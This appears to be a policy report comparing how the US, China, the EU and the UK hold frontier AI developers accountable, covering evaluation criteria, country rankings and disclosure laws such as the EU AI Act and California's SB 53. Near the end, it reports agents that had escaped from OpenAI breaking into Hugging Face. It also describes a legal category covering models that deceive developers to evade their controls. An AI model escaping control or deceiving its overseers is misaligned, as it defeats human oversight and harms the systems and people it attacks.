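# Accountability and public benefit in national AI development systems: how they differ and how to judge them

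## What is compared and what accountability means

A national AI development system is the set of organisations that shape how AI is developed in a country, including the companies that train models, the investors and ministries that pay for them, regulators, testing laboratories and courts. These organisations differ from country to country. The European Union also counts as one system because it legislates on AI for all its member states. People outside such a system have an interest in its accountability and its public benefit, particularly its public-benefit commitments. Accountability roughly means that those who build AI must answer to somebody for how they build it. Public-benefit commitments are promises, binding or not, that AI will serve people beyond its owners and paying customers. A system can have either accountability or public benefit without the other. For example, a government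 could give every school free use of a model whose maker answers to nobody.

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Each law defines them in its own way, and several use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as FLOP. Outsiders can estimate this number even when a developer keeps it secret, as the research group Epoch AI does from hardware details. Developers also differ in how they release their models. Some keep the model on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Others publish the model's learned parameters, called open weights, which anyone may download and run and nobody can recall.

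### Who builds the models and who directs the builders

Companies built more than nine in ten of the world's notable AI models in 2025, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. The chapter counted 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, and one each from France and the United Kingdom. Its web page gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. The counts come from a list that Epoch AI selects by hand and keeps adding to. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", so the figures measure the breadth of a country's AI development more than whether it leads.

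*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) narrows the American frontier field to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No government owns any of them, and private money pays for most of the work. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Quartz's reporting on the AI Index. The Chinese figure excludes government guidance funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000.

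China's list is longer. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax maintain model families, and the food-delivery company Meituan joined them in June 2026. Their best models trail the best American ones. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* listed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 points on a composite index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.

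Who directs these firms is disputed. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, examined more than 6,000 entries in the government's registers of generative AI, up to November 2025, and found private companies ahead throughout. The state-owned operators China Telecom and China Mobile had five and three models respectively. This counts against the common view abroad that the state is in command, although the registers cover only services open to the public and so omit military and in-house work. Shareholdings also suggest that private companies lead. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) finds that the state typically holds a minority stake and works through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers run the business. Local governments also provide money. By Qian's account, one Shanghai district raised its reward for filing a model from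 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. The official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show" is how Yu (2026) sums up the arrangement in *China's Approach to AI*.

All this evidence concerns ownership and money, but a state can also direct a company it does not own. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some leading specialists at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. It seems fair to describe China as a mixture, in which companies largely choose what to build, while the party-state sets the terms and steps in when it thinks the stakes are high enough.

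Few European companies build frontier AI models. Mistral, a French company, made the only open model from outside China to reach the top 25 in a Stanford analysis of 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Google DeepMind, Britain's best-known laboratory, is based in London but owned by an American company. The EU and the UK therefore mostly govern frontier models owned by foreign companies.

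The legal scholar Anu Bradford's popular labels describe the United States as market-driven, the EU as rights-oriented and China as state-led. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* presents them alongside Wenlong Li's objection that such labels overlook disagreements within each system and the gap between legal texts and enforcement. The evidence on Chinese ownership supports Li's objection.

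### What accountability requires

"Accountability" is often used as praise, which doesn't help in comparing countries. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) proposed a definition narrow enough to check. An actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is any person or body the actor answers to, such as a regulator, court, parliament or electorate.

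Suppose a company called Larkspur has a new model. A safety framework is the document in which a developer says which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. In its framework, Larkspur promises to delay release if the model scores 50 or more on a test of hacking skill. The model scores 48, and Larkspur releases it. Two months later, criminals use it to break into a hospital's network.

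Larkspur is the actor. Some writers, including Kun in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), ask whether an AI system could itself answer for what it does, but a regulator has to deal with its makers. The regulator is the forum, and the duty comes from a law that obliges developers to report serious incidents. A blog post written voluntarily would not involve such a duty. The conduct at issue is Larkspur's own testing and its decision to release the model. Larkspur explains this conduct by setting out what the tests were, and justifies it by giving reasons why 48 was good enough when the test had a margin of error of five points. The regulator then asks questions, such as why the testers got only four days, and judges that the testing was too short. The consequence might be a fine, an order to withdraw the model, or a public reprimand that loses Larkspur customers.

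Disclosure is the information Larkspur hands over, whether confidentially to the regulator or to everyone. If a laboratory independent of Larkspur reran the hacking test, that would be verification. Outcome evidence differs from both because it concerns harms, safety or benefits in the world, such as whether hospitals suffer fewer computer break-ins once such a law exists.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argued that the actor must also face a possible sanction, because otherwise it is merely supplying information. The sanction need not be imposed, so a regulator that questions Larkspur and decides not to penalize it has still held it to account. The forum also does not have to impose the sanction itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot, so they rely on a parliament or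 a minister to act on their findings.

The bodies that know the most about AI models often have no control over their release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as having the most model-testing expertise in the American government. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot control whether they are released.

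Bovens was writing about officials and EU institutions, whose power comes indirectly from voters, but nobody elected Larkspur. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the definition to machine learning and bases accountability on harm instead, arguing that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. By that standard, the hospital's patients belong there, and a hearing between only the company and the regulator leaves out the people with the most to complain about.

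Companies also make it harder to identify the actor. Suppose Larkspur had published open weights, a second firm had removed the safeguards and a third had hosted the result. Bovens described a similar difficulty inside large organisations as "the problem of many hands". One common remedy is to hold the whole organisation to account, but that does not help when the people involved work for three different companies.

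### Transparency, responsibility, liability and control

If Larkspur published a 200-page report on its testing in a country where nobody had the power to question the company or act on the report, it would be transparent but not accountable. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) borrows a contrast for this difference, between "see for yourself how it works" and "let me tell you how it works, and why". The line can blur, because Bovens allows that a journalist may be a forum and bad publicity a consequence, but Larkspur would still have no obligation to reply. A company can also be accountable without being transparent to the public. Larkspur could give the report to a regulator in secret, face a month of questions and have to retrain the model, and the public would never hear of it.

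*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) uses "responsibility" to cover obligations defined in advance. For example, Larkspur's framework may name a head of testing, who is then responsible for the hacking test. She is still not accountable for it if nobody ever asks whether she ran it properly.

Liability is legal responsibility backed by sanctions. Larkspur might pay the hospital a settlement without having to explain anything. A parliamentary committee might also question its chief executive for a day and shame the company into withdrawing the model, even if the company had broken no law and owed no money. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* treats responsibility and liability as parts of accountability. That definition is too broad for comparing countries, because a national system can have plenty of either and still let developers avoid answering any questions.

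Control is broader than accountability. A government has power over a company when it gives orders, hands out subsidies or refuses permission to travel, but Bovens would call this accountability only if the company had to explain itself to someone. China's travel rules for AI specialists look like this kind of control. Asia Society describes a similar American case from 2026, in which an order under export law barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

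### Answering upward and answering outward

The four systems differ most in whom developers answer to. In upward accountability, developers answer to the state, whether a ministry, a regulator or a ruling party. In outward accountability, they answer to the public through elections, the press, organised groups, or courts that an injured person can use.

Chinese developers answer to the state, and since 2023 they have had to file public-facing models with regulators before launch, a process that Qian estimates takes two to five months. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* observes that the large laboratories depend for their permits on the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, also describes duties to build in filters that block prohibited content. This system can meet every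 item on Bovens's list, with a duty, questions, judgement and heavy consequences, but it does not by itself give users with a grievance anyone to complain to.

In a democracy, the two directions of accountability can connect. A regulator answers to a minister, the minister to parliament and parliament to voters, so a company that reports to the regulator is indirectly accountable to the public. How well this works depends on the information passed along at each step. In June 2026, according to Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations, and the benchmark for dangerous hacking ability under that month's executive order is classified. The public may end up learning less even as American developers tell the state more.

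China has some outward routes of accountability. Distelhorst (2013), in *Publicity-Driven Accountability in China*, argued from fieldwork that unelected officials respond to critical news coverage, partly because it exposes subordinates who have strayed from what their superiors want. This outward pressure therefore works partly through the hierarchy.

Pressure from above may also fail to benefit the public, even as a side effect. Zhong and Zeng (2024), in *Does top-down accountability promote responsiveness?*, ran a survey experiment with 923 Chinese bureaucrats and found them less responsive to citizens' needs when they faced a risk of sanction. The subjects were officials, so the result applies to AI companies only by analogy.

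### The home country and the regulating country

A developer's home country is usually where it has its headquarters, but whether a law applies can also depend on where people use a model or whether the technology crosses a border. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market wherever their developers are based. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act against providers of these models, therefore supervises leading companies that are mostly based outside the EU.

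A home state may also regulate some of what its companies do abroad. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account affiliated with state television, that the rules would cover transferring a model overseas or running it on servers there, but not foreigners' use of it through websites and apps. The same account announced that two companies had already registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

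The draft controls do not cover someone in Brazil who uses DeepSeek's website, and Qian notes that the Chinese registers leave out overseas operations. Brazil's own AI bill was still in the lower house when Oweke surveyed national rules in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, so the user has only general law to rely on. Oweke also argues more broadly that companies deploy AI across borders with no accountability to the people it affects, and gives the example of cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose patients not represented in the training data.

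Even a company's home country can be in dispute. Manus, an AI company, started in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion, and the Chinese government demanded that Meta unwind the purchase.

### The institutions in the four systems

In the table below, a forum for appeal is a place to challenge a regulator's decision. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a dedicated AI regulator, so existing bodies share the work. The UK has a government body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute (AISI). China has no single counterpart. Asia Society describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as a network that runs no tests itself, though several of its members do. For China, the table lists the formal routes for challenging an administrative decision. In *Mechanisms of Accountability for the Realization of the Right to Health*, Qiu and MacNaughton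 (2017) found that political and less formal routes were also worth examining in the field of health.

| System | Main developers | Main regulator | Main testing body | Main forum for appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | No single one: Department of Commerce, Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | CAISI | Federal and state courts |
| China | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | CAC | No single one: Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes | Administrative reconsideration bodies, people's courts |
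| European Union | Mistral | AI Office | AI Office | General Court, Court of Justice of the EU |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | No single one: Ofcom, the data-protection and competition regulators | AISI | Tribunals, High Court |

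## Choosing the criteria and the rule for combining them

To judge whether a country's institutions work, an assessor needs criteria, and should write them down before looking at any country. An assessor who starts with a favourite system will tend to pick criteria it meets, such as the number of statutes for an admirer of the EU or the number of AI models for an admirer of the United States. In *Does Public Accountability Work?*, Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008) argued that the debate about accountability lacked standards. Some people complained of too little accountability and others of too much, but hardly anyone specified how they were measuring it.

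### Three tests of accountability

Bovens and his co-authors proposed three tests, one for each reason people usually give for wanting accountability.

The test of democratic control is whether voters and their representatives can find out what an actor has done and get it to change course. In the invented case of Larkspur and the hospital break-in, the country would pass if parliament learned how short the company's testing had been and could make it test longer next time.

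To meet the test of preventing abuse of power, a forum needs enough investigative power to uncover wrongdoing, a reason to look for it, and sanctions that would deter it. A regulator that could demand Larkspur's raw test records and block a release would do well on this test even if no voter ever heard of the case.

Under the learning test, accountability should make the actor better at its job. The paper calls this keeping actors "smart and sharp", as distinct from preventing abuse, or keeping "the bastards honest". Larkspur would need accurate and timely criticism from a forum strong enough for the company to take seriously, yet safe enough for its engineers to admit mistakes.

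These aims can conflict. If the regulator fines Larkspur for every near miss its engineers report, the fines increase deterrence but reduce learning, because the engineers will stop reporting near misses. Similarly, a court that strikes down laws may prevent abuses of power while limiting what an elected majority can do.

An arrangement can also pass one test and fail the other two. Bovens and colleagues studied the oversight boards of eight Dutch government agencies. The boards met the agencies' managers about every two months, discussed major decisions before they reached the minister, and gave advice that the managers valued. They did well on learning, but they hardly ever used their powers to investigate, and when an agency fell out with its minister, the board tended to side with the agency. In 2004 there was a scandal over what the social security agency UWV had spent on its new head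 office. Its board had approved the general guidelines for the move but failed to monitor how managers applied them. CAISI's voluntary testing also depends on good relations with developers, so it may well show the same pattern, with useful advice but little protection against a developer that behaves badly.

More accountability is not always better. Bovens and colleagues describe an overload, in which forums take up too much of an actor's time, apply contradictory criteria, or set standards that are far beyond anyone's good practice or that invite evasion. Actors may also become skilled at satisfying their forums without improving at their work. A country therefore gets no credit under these tests just for having many rules.

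The tests come with a warning that they assume a clear chain of who answers to whom, which AI development rarely has. So an assessor has to apply them to one relationship at a time, such as Larkspur's with its regulator or the regulator's with parliament.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

AI laws rely heavily on disclosure, so it is important to know when disclosure has any effect. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes an "action cycle". People must receive the information, understand it and use it in their choices. The company must then notice the changed choices and respond by reducing the risk. For example, Los Angeles County grades restaurants for hygiene. When diners see a bad grade and eat elsewhere, the owner notices the empty tables and cleans the kitchen.

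Suppose Larkspur publishes 200 pages on its testing. The hospital's purchasing manager probably never opens the report. If she does, the hacking score of 48 means little to her, because a rival company used a different test. Even if she manages to compare the two models and buys the rival's, criminals can still use Larkspur's to attack her hospital.

*Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) lists six conditions under which disclosure works best, and frontier AI meets only some of them. Developers know things about their models that outsiders do not, and disclosure could close that gap. Developers can also act on what they find, by retraining or delaying a model. But people do not agree on how to measure the risks, the results are hard to explain simply, and few users have the time or knowledge to act on them.

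The sixth condition for relying on disclosure, that it is acceptable for some people to end up safer than others, is the hardest to meet. The US Congress banned leaded petrol rather than requiring labels showing its lead content and leaving the choice to drivers, because it would not accept some communities breathing more lead than others. Severe misuse of AI seems closer to this case, because the victims never chose the model. Disclosure to consumers is therefore a poor main defence against such misuse, although it might work well for something like a chatbot's privacy settings.

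But regulators, journalists and insurers can read reports that consumers will not. Weil and colleagues also point to chemical companies that cut their toxic pollution once they had to disclose it, before the press or the public had reacted. A report that nobody reads may still do some good if its author expected people to read it. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, argues that disclosure laws have different aims and so should not all be judged by one standard of success. A law meant to change developers' conduct can succeed even if users ignore the reports.

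Disclosure can also backfire. A hospital that must report some aspects of patient safety may let unreported risks grow, or turn away high-risk patients. A developer that must publish one hacking score could likewise concentrate on that test and neglect the rest. Fung and colleagues therefore want penalties for misreporting and checks on the figures. When they wrote in 2007, nobody systematically audited what American companies reported about their toxic pollution, so nobody knew how accurate it was.

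Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, assessed eight major American disclosure policies and found that the most important condition was that the information become part of the routines of both those who use it and those who disclose it. An assessor can check this directly by asking whether the hospital's purchasing form has a line for the hacking score, and whether the score comes up at the meeting where Larkspur decides on a release.

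### A ladder of evidence

A law may exist for years without anything improving, so it helps to sort evidence by how close it is to the results people care about.

| Rung | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A rule exists | A law requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it | Developers may ignore the law |
| 2. Developers follow the rule | Larkspur publishes its framework and reports a hacking score of 48 | The score may be wrong |
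| 3. Somebody independent verifies the claim | A laboratory that does not depend on Larkspur reruns the test and gets 47 | Larkspur may have planned to release the model whatever the score |
| 4. Conduct changes | Larkspur delays its next model by a month to fix a weakness the laboratory found | The fix may protect nobody |
| 5. Outcomes improve | Criminals using AI break into fewer hospitals | Something else, such as better hospital software, may be the cause |

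The rungs do not have to be reached in this order. A company may change its conduct without any law, and hospitals may become safer in a country where nobody verifies anything. The ladder helps keep claims within what the evidence supports. For example, "The country requires safety testing" is a claim on the first rung, and it gives no reason to believe that anyone is safer. Even a claim on the top rung does not establish what caused the improvement, which is a separate and harder problem.

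For many criteria, no country has evidence on the top rung of the ladder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the standardized data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. An assessor should leave such cells blank, because filling them with the most closely related law would count evidence from the bottom of the ladder as evidence from the top.

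### Separate criteria for safety and broad benefit

Safety and broad benefit need separate criteria because improving one can worsen the other. Stanford HAI reports research in which improving safety reduced accuracy and improving privacy reduced fairness. A single score for "responsible AI" would hide these trade-offs.

The criterion for safety could be that AI development causes few severe harms and that developers find dangerous abilities before release. One indicator, on the third rung, is the share of frontier models released in a year that an independent body tested before launch, with enough access to repeat the developer's own tests. For the fifth rung, an assessor could count serious incidents relative to how much people use AI, provided that the countries define an incident in the same way. Stanford HAI reports that documented AI incidents are rising, but raw counts mislead because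 a country that starts requiring reports will record more incidents even if nothing has become more dangerous. A third useful indicator is the time between an incident and its report, which shows whether the reporting system works.

Broad benefit could mean that people who neither own nor pay for AI are measurably better off because of it. One indicator is the gap in use between the richest and poorest fifths of the population, or between towns and countryside, which an average would not reveal. For example, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* puts the share of the world's population that has used generative AI at 53%, but that could mean nearly everybody in some places and nearly nobody in others. Use is also weak evidence of benefit, since people can use a tool every day and gain little. A better indicator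 is the result in a public service, such as the wait for a medical scan in districts that adopted AI compared with similar districts that did not. An assessor could also test whether models work as well in a country's minority languages as in its main one.

### Whether the yardstick is itself national

Any list of criteria is open to the objection that it reflects the values of a particular place. European rules are rooted in fundamental rights such as dignity, equality and privacy, according to the University of Turku's comparison. American federal policy gives priority to private innovation, and the federal framework of March 2026 opposed creating a new AI regulator and treated American dominance in AI as a strategic goal. China tries to balance development with security and puts great weight on social stability. Awarding points for privacy will therefore favour the EU, while points for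 new models will favour the United States and points for public order will favour China.

Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, counted what policy texts from 2017 to 2024 mention and found differences in emphasis. Binding legislation made up 37.9% of the references to regulatory approaches in the Chinese texts. On global matters, the EU texts focused most on cross-border data flows and the American texts on international cooperation. Counts like these show what drafters wrote about, which may differ from what their governments do.

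The objection is strongest against the test of democratic control. That test presupposes elected representatives, so China fails it regardless of its AI rules.

One way to avoid imposing a foreign standard is to use criteria that the EU, the United States and China all profess, such as whether AI-generated content is labelled. The University of Turku finds that all three favour stricter treatment for riskier uses, require some transparency, and have rules or proposals for labelling such content. They agree less than this suggests, though, because they use the same word for different practices. Transparency in China includes filing details of an algorithm with the state, so an assessor should score what the public learns separately from what the regulator learns.

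Another reply is to judge each government by its own promises, for instance by asking whether American policy has produced innovation and security. This is reasonable up to a point, but it rewards low ambitions, because a government that promises nothing cannot fail this test.

The most convincing reply, at least for safety, is that some things count as harms under every official philosophy. For example, no government wants criminals breaking into its hospitals' computers. That argument gives little support to contested values such as free expression, and it does not justify the democratic test. The test is still worth keeping, because countries differ in whether people affected by AI have any say over it, and leaving this out for the sake of neutrality would also be taking a side. Its result is best reported in a separate column, which readers who reject the test can ignore.

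So the objection weakens the case for a single overall score more than the case for the criteria themselves. Bovens and colleagues reached much the same view about their own tests. The tests don't provide a final verdict, because any verdict depends on how much weight the assessor gives each one, and that choice reflects the assessor's ideology.

### What published country rankings count

Several organisations publish overall scores anyway. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares these indexes by their indicators, groupings and weights, and leaves the countries' results aside. That is a good way to approach any ranking, because the results mean little until the reader knows what went into them.

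The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries. The Global Center on AI Governance hired a local expert in each one, and together they collected more than 68,000 data points covering November 2023 to September 2025. The index has three pillars: government policy, the work of civil society, and enabling conditions. Norway has the highest score, 74.66 out of 100. The United States scores 53.34 and China 43.58, and the average is about 35.

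Most of this evidence is on the two lowest rungs. A policy counts even if it is non-binding, as 164 of the 215 recent frameworks in the index are. The second edition looks more closely at implementation, such as institutions, budgets and monitoring, and found evidence of it in 55% of the cases where a framework was active. But a budget shows only that a government acted on its policy, not that developers complied. A few findings go further, such as credible evidence that governments in 35 countries misused AI.

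Norway, Italy and Ireland rank highest in the index, but none of them had a company on Stanford's list of notable models for 2025. A country may rank high because it has good rules for using AI in schools and welfare offices, so its rank may be a poor guide to how it handles frontier developers.

Changes in rank over time are also hard to interpret. The Global Center on AI Governance (2024) placed the United States fifth in the first edition of its ranking, and the second edition places it outside the top fifteen. Both American policy and the ranking method changed between editions, so the fall does not show that American governance became worse.

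The AI and Democratic Values Index rates 80 countries on 12 metrics of alignment with democratic values. Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom lead the 2025 edition, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). The metrics cover whether a country is implementing UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* reports that many countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia made progress on this by completing UNESCO's readiness assessment. A government that completes the assessment has done more than adopt a rule, but that is still far from changing how any developer behaves.

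The two indexes rate South Korea differently, even though they sound as if they measure similar things. South Korea is among the five leaders on democratic values, but it scores 47.69 on responsible AI, behind the Kyrgyz Republic.

A third ranking comes from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which has the backing of China's central government and of Shanghai. It compared 40 countries on capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The United States came first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), and China's best score was for inclusiveness. Capability measures strength in AI more than how well a country governs it, and including it probably helps both countries. Crude national bias would not explain why a Chinese centre put the United States first, but the choice of what to count moves China from well outside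 the leading group in the responsible-AI index to second place here.

The two announcements and the China Daily article give ranks but not the weight of each component, even though changing the weights or the rule for combining the scores can reverse a ranking.

### Averages, weakest links and floors

Suppose an assessor scores three invented countries, Aster, Birch and Cedar, from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Before scoring, she writes down what the numbers mean and sets the weight of each criterion, giving the most to safety. For verification, 0 might mean that nobody outside the company checks anything, 2 that testers chosen by the company run checks, and 4 that an independent body runs its own tests and publishes the results.

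| Criterion | Weight | Aster | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 10% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Verification | 20% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Consequences after a failure | 20% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety | 30% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Broad benefit | 20% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Weighted average** | | **3.2** | **2.8** | **2.2** |
| **Weakest criterion** | | **0** | **1** | **2** |

Aster's weighted average is 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2, which puts it first, with Birch second and Cedar last. Ranking by the lowest score instead reverses the order. Cedar comes first with mediocre scores on every criterion, and Aster comes last because nobody verifies anything there.

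The averages also depend on the weights. If the assessor raises the weight on verification from 20% to 30% and reduces the other weights in proportion, Birch scores higher than Aster, 2.825 to 2.8. Someone who thinks 30% is as reasonable as 20% has no grounds for calling Aster the better system.

Aster gets 4 for safety, but with no verification, that score rests on what its companies say about themselves. The assessor could cap the safety score at 1 when the figures are unchecked. Aster's average would then drop to 2.3, well behind Birch and barely ahead of Cedar.

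A weighted average is appropriate when a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another and the assessor can defend the weights. Different forms of broad benefit can often offset one another in this way. For example, free access through schools and libraries can compensate for a high subscription price. Averaging also treats a rise in score from 0 to 1 as worth as much as a rise from 3 to 4, which is often doubtful.

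The lowest score should determine the overall result when the criteria depend on one another, or when a failure would be irreversible. Disclosure, verification and consequences depend on one another because a regulator that receives false reports will punish the wrong companies, and excellent reports achieve little if nobody can act on them. But this rule is harsh. It treats Aster, with four perfect scores and one zero, the same as a country with five zeros, and it gives a government no credit for improving anything except its worst score. A single scoring mistake can also determine the result.

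A compromise is to set a minimum score for every criterion and average the scores of the countries that meet it. With a minimum of 1, Aster is excluded and Birch ranks above Cedar. With a minimum of 2, only Cedar is left. Each of the three countries therefore comes first under some reasonable rule, so an assessor has to choose the rule before seeing the scores. For real systems, the most defensible choice is to score accountability by its weakest part, average the forms of broad benefit, and report safety separately, without combining the three into one number.

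## What each country requires developers to disclose

Legal duties are only the weakest level of evidence, but countries already differ widely in the duties they impose. Some laws require developers to publish information, while others require them to give it to an authority in confidence. Many duties concern content and users, such as labelling AI-generated pictures. Others concern dangerous capabilities, meaning harmful things a model could help somebody do or might do by itself, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. A country can have many duties of one kind and almost none of the other.

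### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested their models and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build products on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers need a policy for respecting copyright, and they must publish a summary of the content they used for training, which is the only one of these items the public is sure to see. Providers that release open weights under a free licence can skip the documentation, unless the Act classifies the model as posing systemic risk.

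Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act sets no size threshold.

The higher class consists of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model trained with less compute, for instance because a large number of businesses use it.

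Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it; assess and reduce the systemic risks; protect the model against theft; and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties concern dangerous capabilities. A Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives more detail and lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people.

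A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a safety framework and, before releasing each model, a report on it. The company sends both to the AI Office but publishes only summaries, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. If Larkspur had signed, the AI Office would learn why the company thought a hacking score of 48 was low enough, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model might learn very little.

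The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028. The starting date of the rules for general-purpose models did not change, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August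 2027 to comply.

Article 50 of the Act requires developers to ensure that chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine, and that generators put machine-readable marks on synthetic pictures, sound, video and text. The amendments gave developers of generators already on the market a few extra months to add the marks.

### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal statute of this kind, so the duties come from the states. California acted first, with Senate Bill 53. The bill took effect on 1 January 2026 under the ordinary rule for Californian statutes, because it had no urgency clause, though secondary accounts disagree about the date. The National Law Review also gives 1 January 2026 and adds that some provisions follow a year later. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which the governor signed in September, also puts the start in 2026.

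*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a model. The report contains mostly information for users, including the release date, the languages the model handles, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part in them. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days.

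The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

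Some information goes only to the state. In California, large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments for released models, but they send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes this less exactly, as developers reporting their catastrophic-risk assessments to California. Incident reports go to the same office and are exempt from public-records requests. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they left out and why.

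Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use, because legislating early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. That seems a fair defence of a modest statute, but only if its duties cover the events that lawmakers most need to know about.

SB 53's reporting rules did not cover an important incident in July 2026, when agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This may be because an intrusion into someone else's computers can fall outside all four categories of incident that developers must report. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must meet the threshold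 of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category requires no injury, and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act started out tougher but ended up close to California's law, SB 53. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as aligning it with the California law. Both laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. They also share a revenue threshold of $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that this replaced a definition based on computing in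 the New York law. New York goes further by requiring developers to file disclosures with the state. Davis Polk lists this duty alongside published risk documents and incident reports. The state's financial regulator can write detailed rules, so the duties may grow without a new statute.

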